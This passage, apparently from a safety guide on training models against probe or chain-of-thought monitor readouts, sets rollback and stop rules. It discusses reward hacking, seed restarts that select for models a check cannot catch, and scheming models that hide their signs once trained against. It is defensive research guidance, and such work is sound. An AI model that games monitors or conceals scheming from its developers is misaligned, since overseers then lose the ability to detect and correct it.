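- Roll back to the last checkpoint that passed if the gold measure stalls or falls while the readout score rises, if a reserved check fails, or if a new kind of bad output earns good scores. Restarting with a different random seed until the check passes only searches for a model that it can't catch, so the developer should change something that could have caused the failure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists options such as repairing the task that invited the misbehaviour, or discarding flagged outputs instead of penalising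 them. Adding the failed check to the reward would use it up. The number of attempts needs a limit too, because a check that wrongly passes 10% of broken runs has a 34% chance of passing at least one of four.
- Stop training on the readout if there is no independent gold measure for the concept, if the bad behaviour persists and neither a refitted probe nor an intervention can find the concept, or if the attempts run out. Stop also if the model seems to be scheming, which means working against its developers in secret. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends not deploying such a model at all. If the developer trained it until the signs disappeared, they could no longer tell whether it had stopped scheming or had only stopped showing it.
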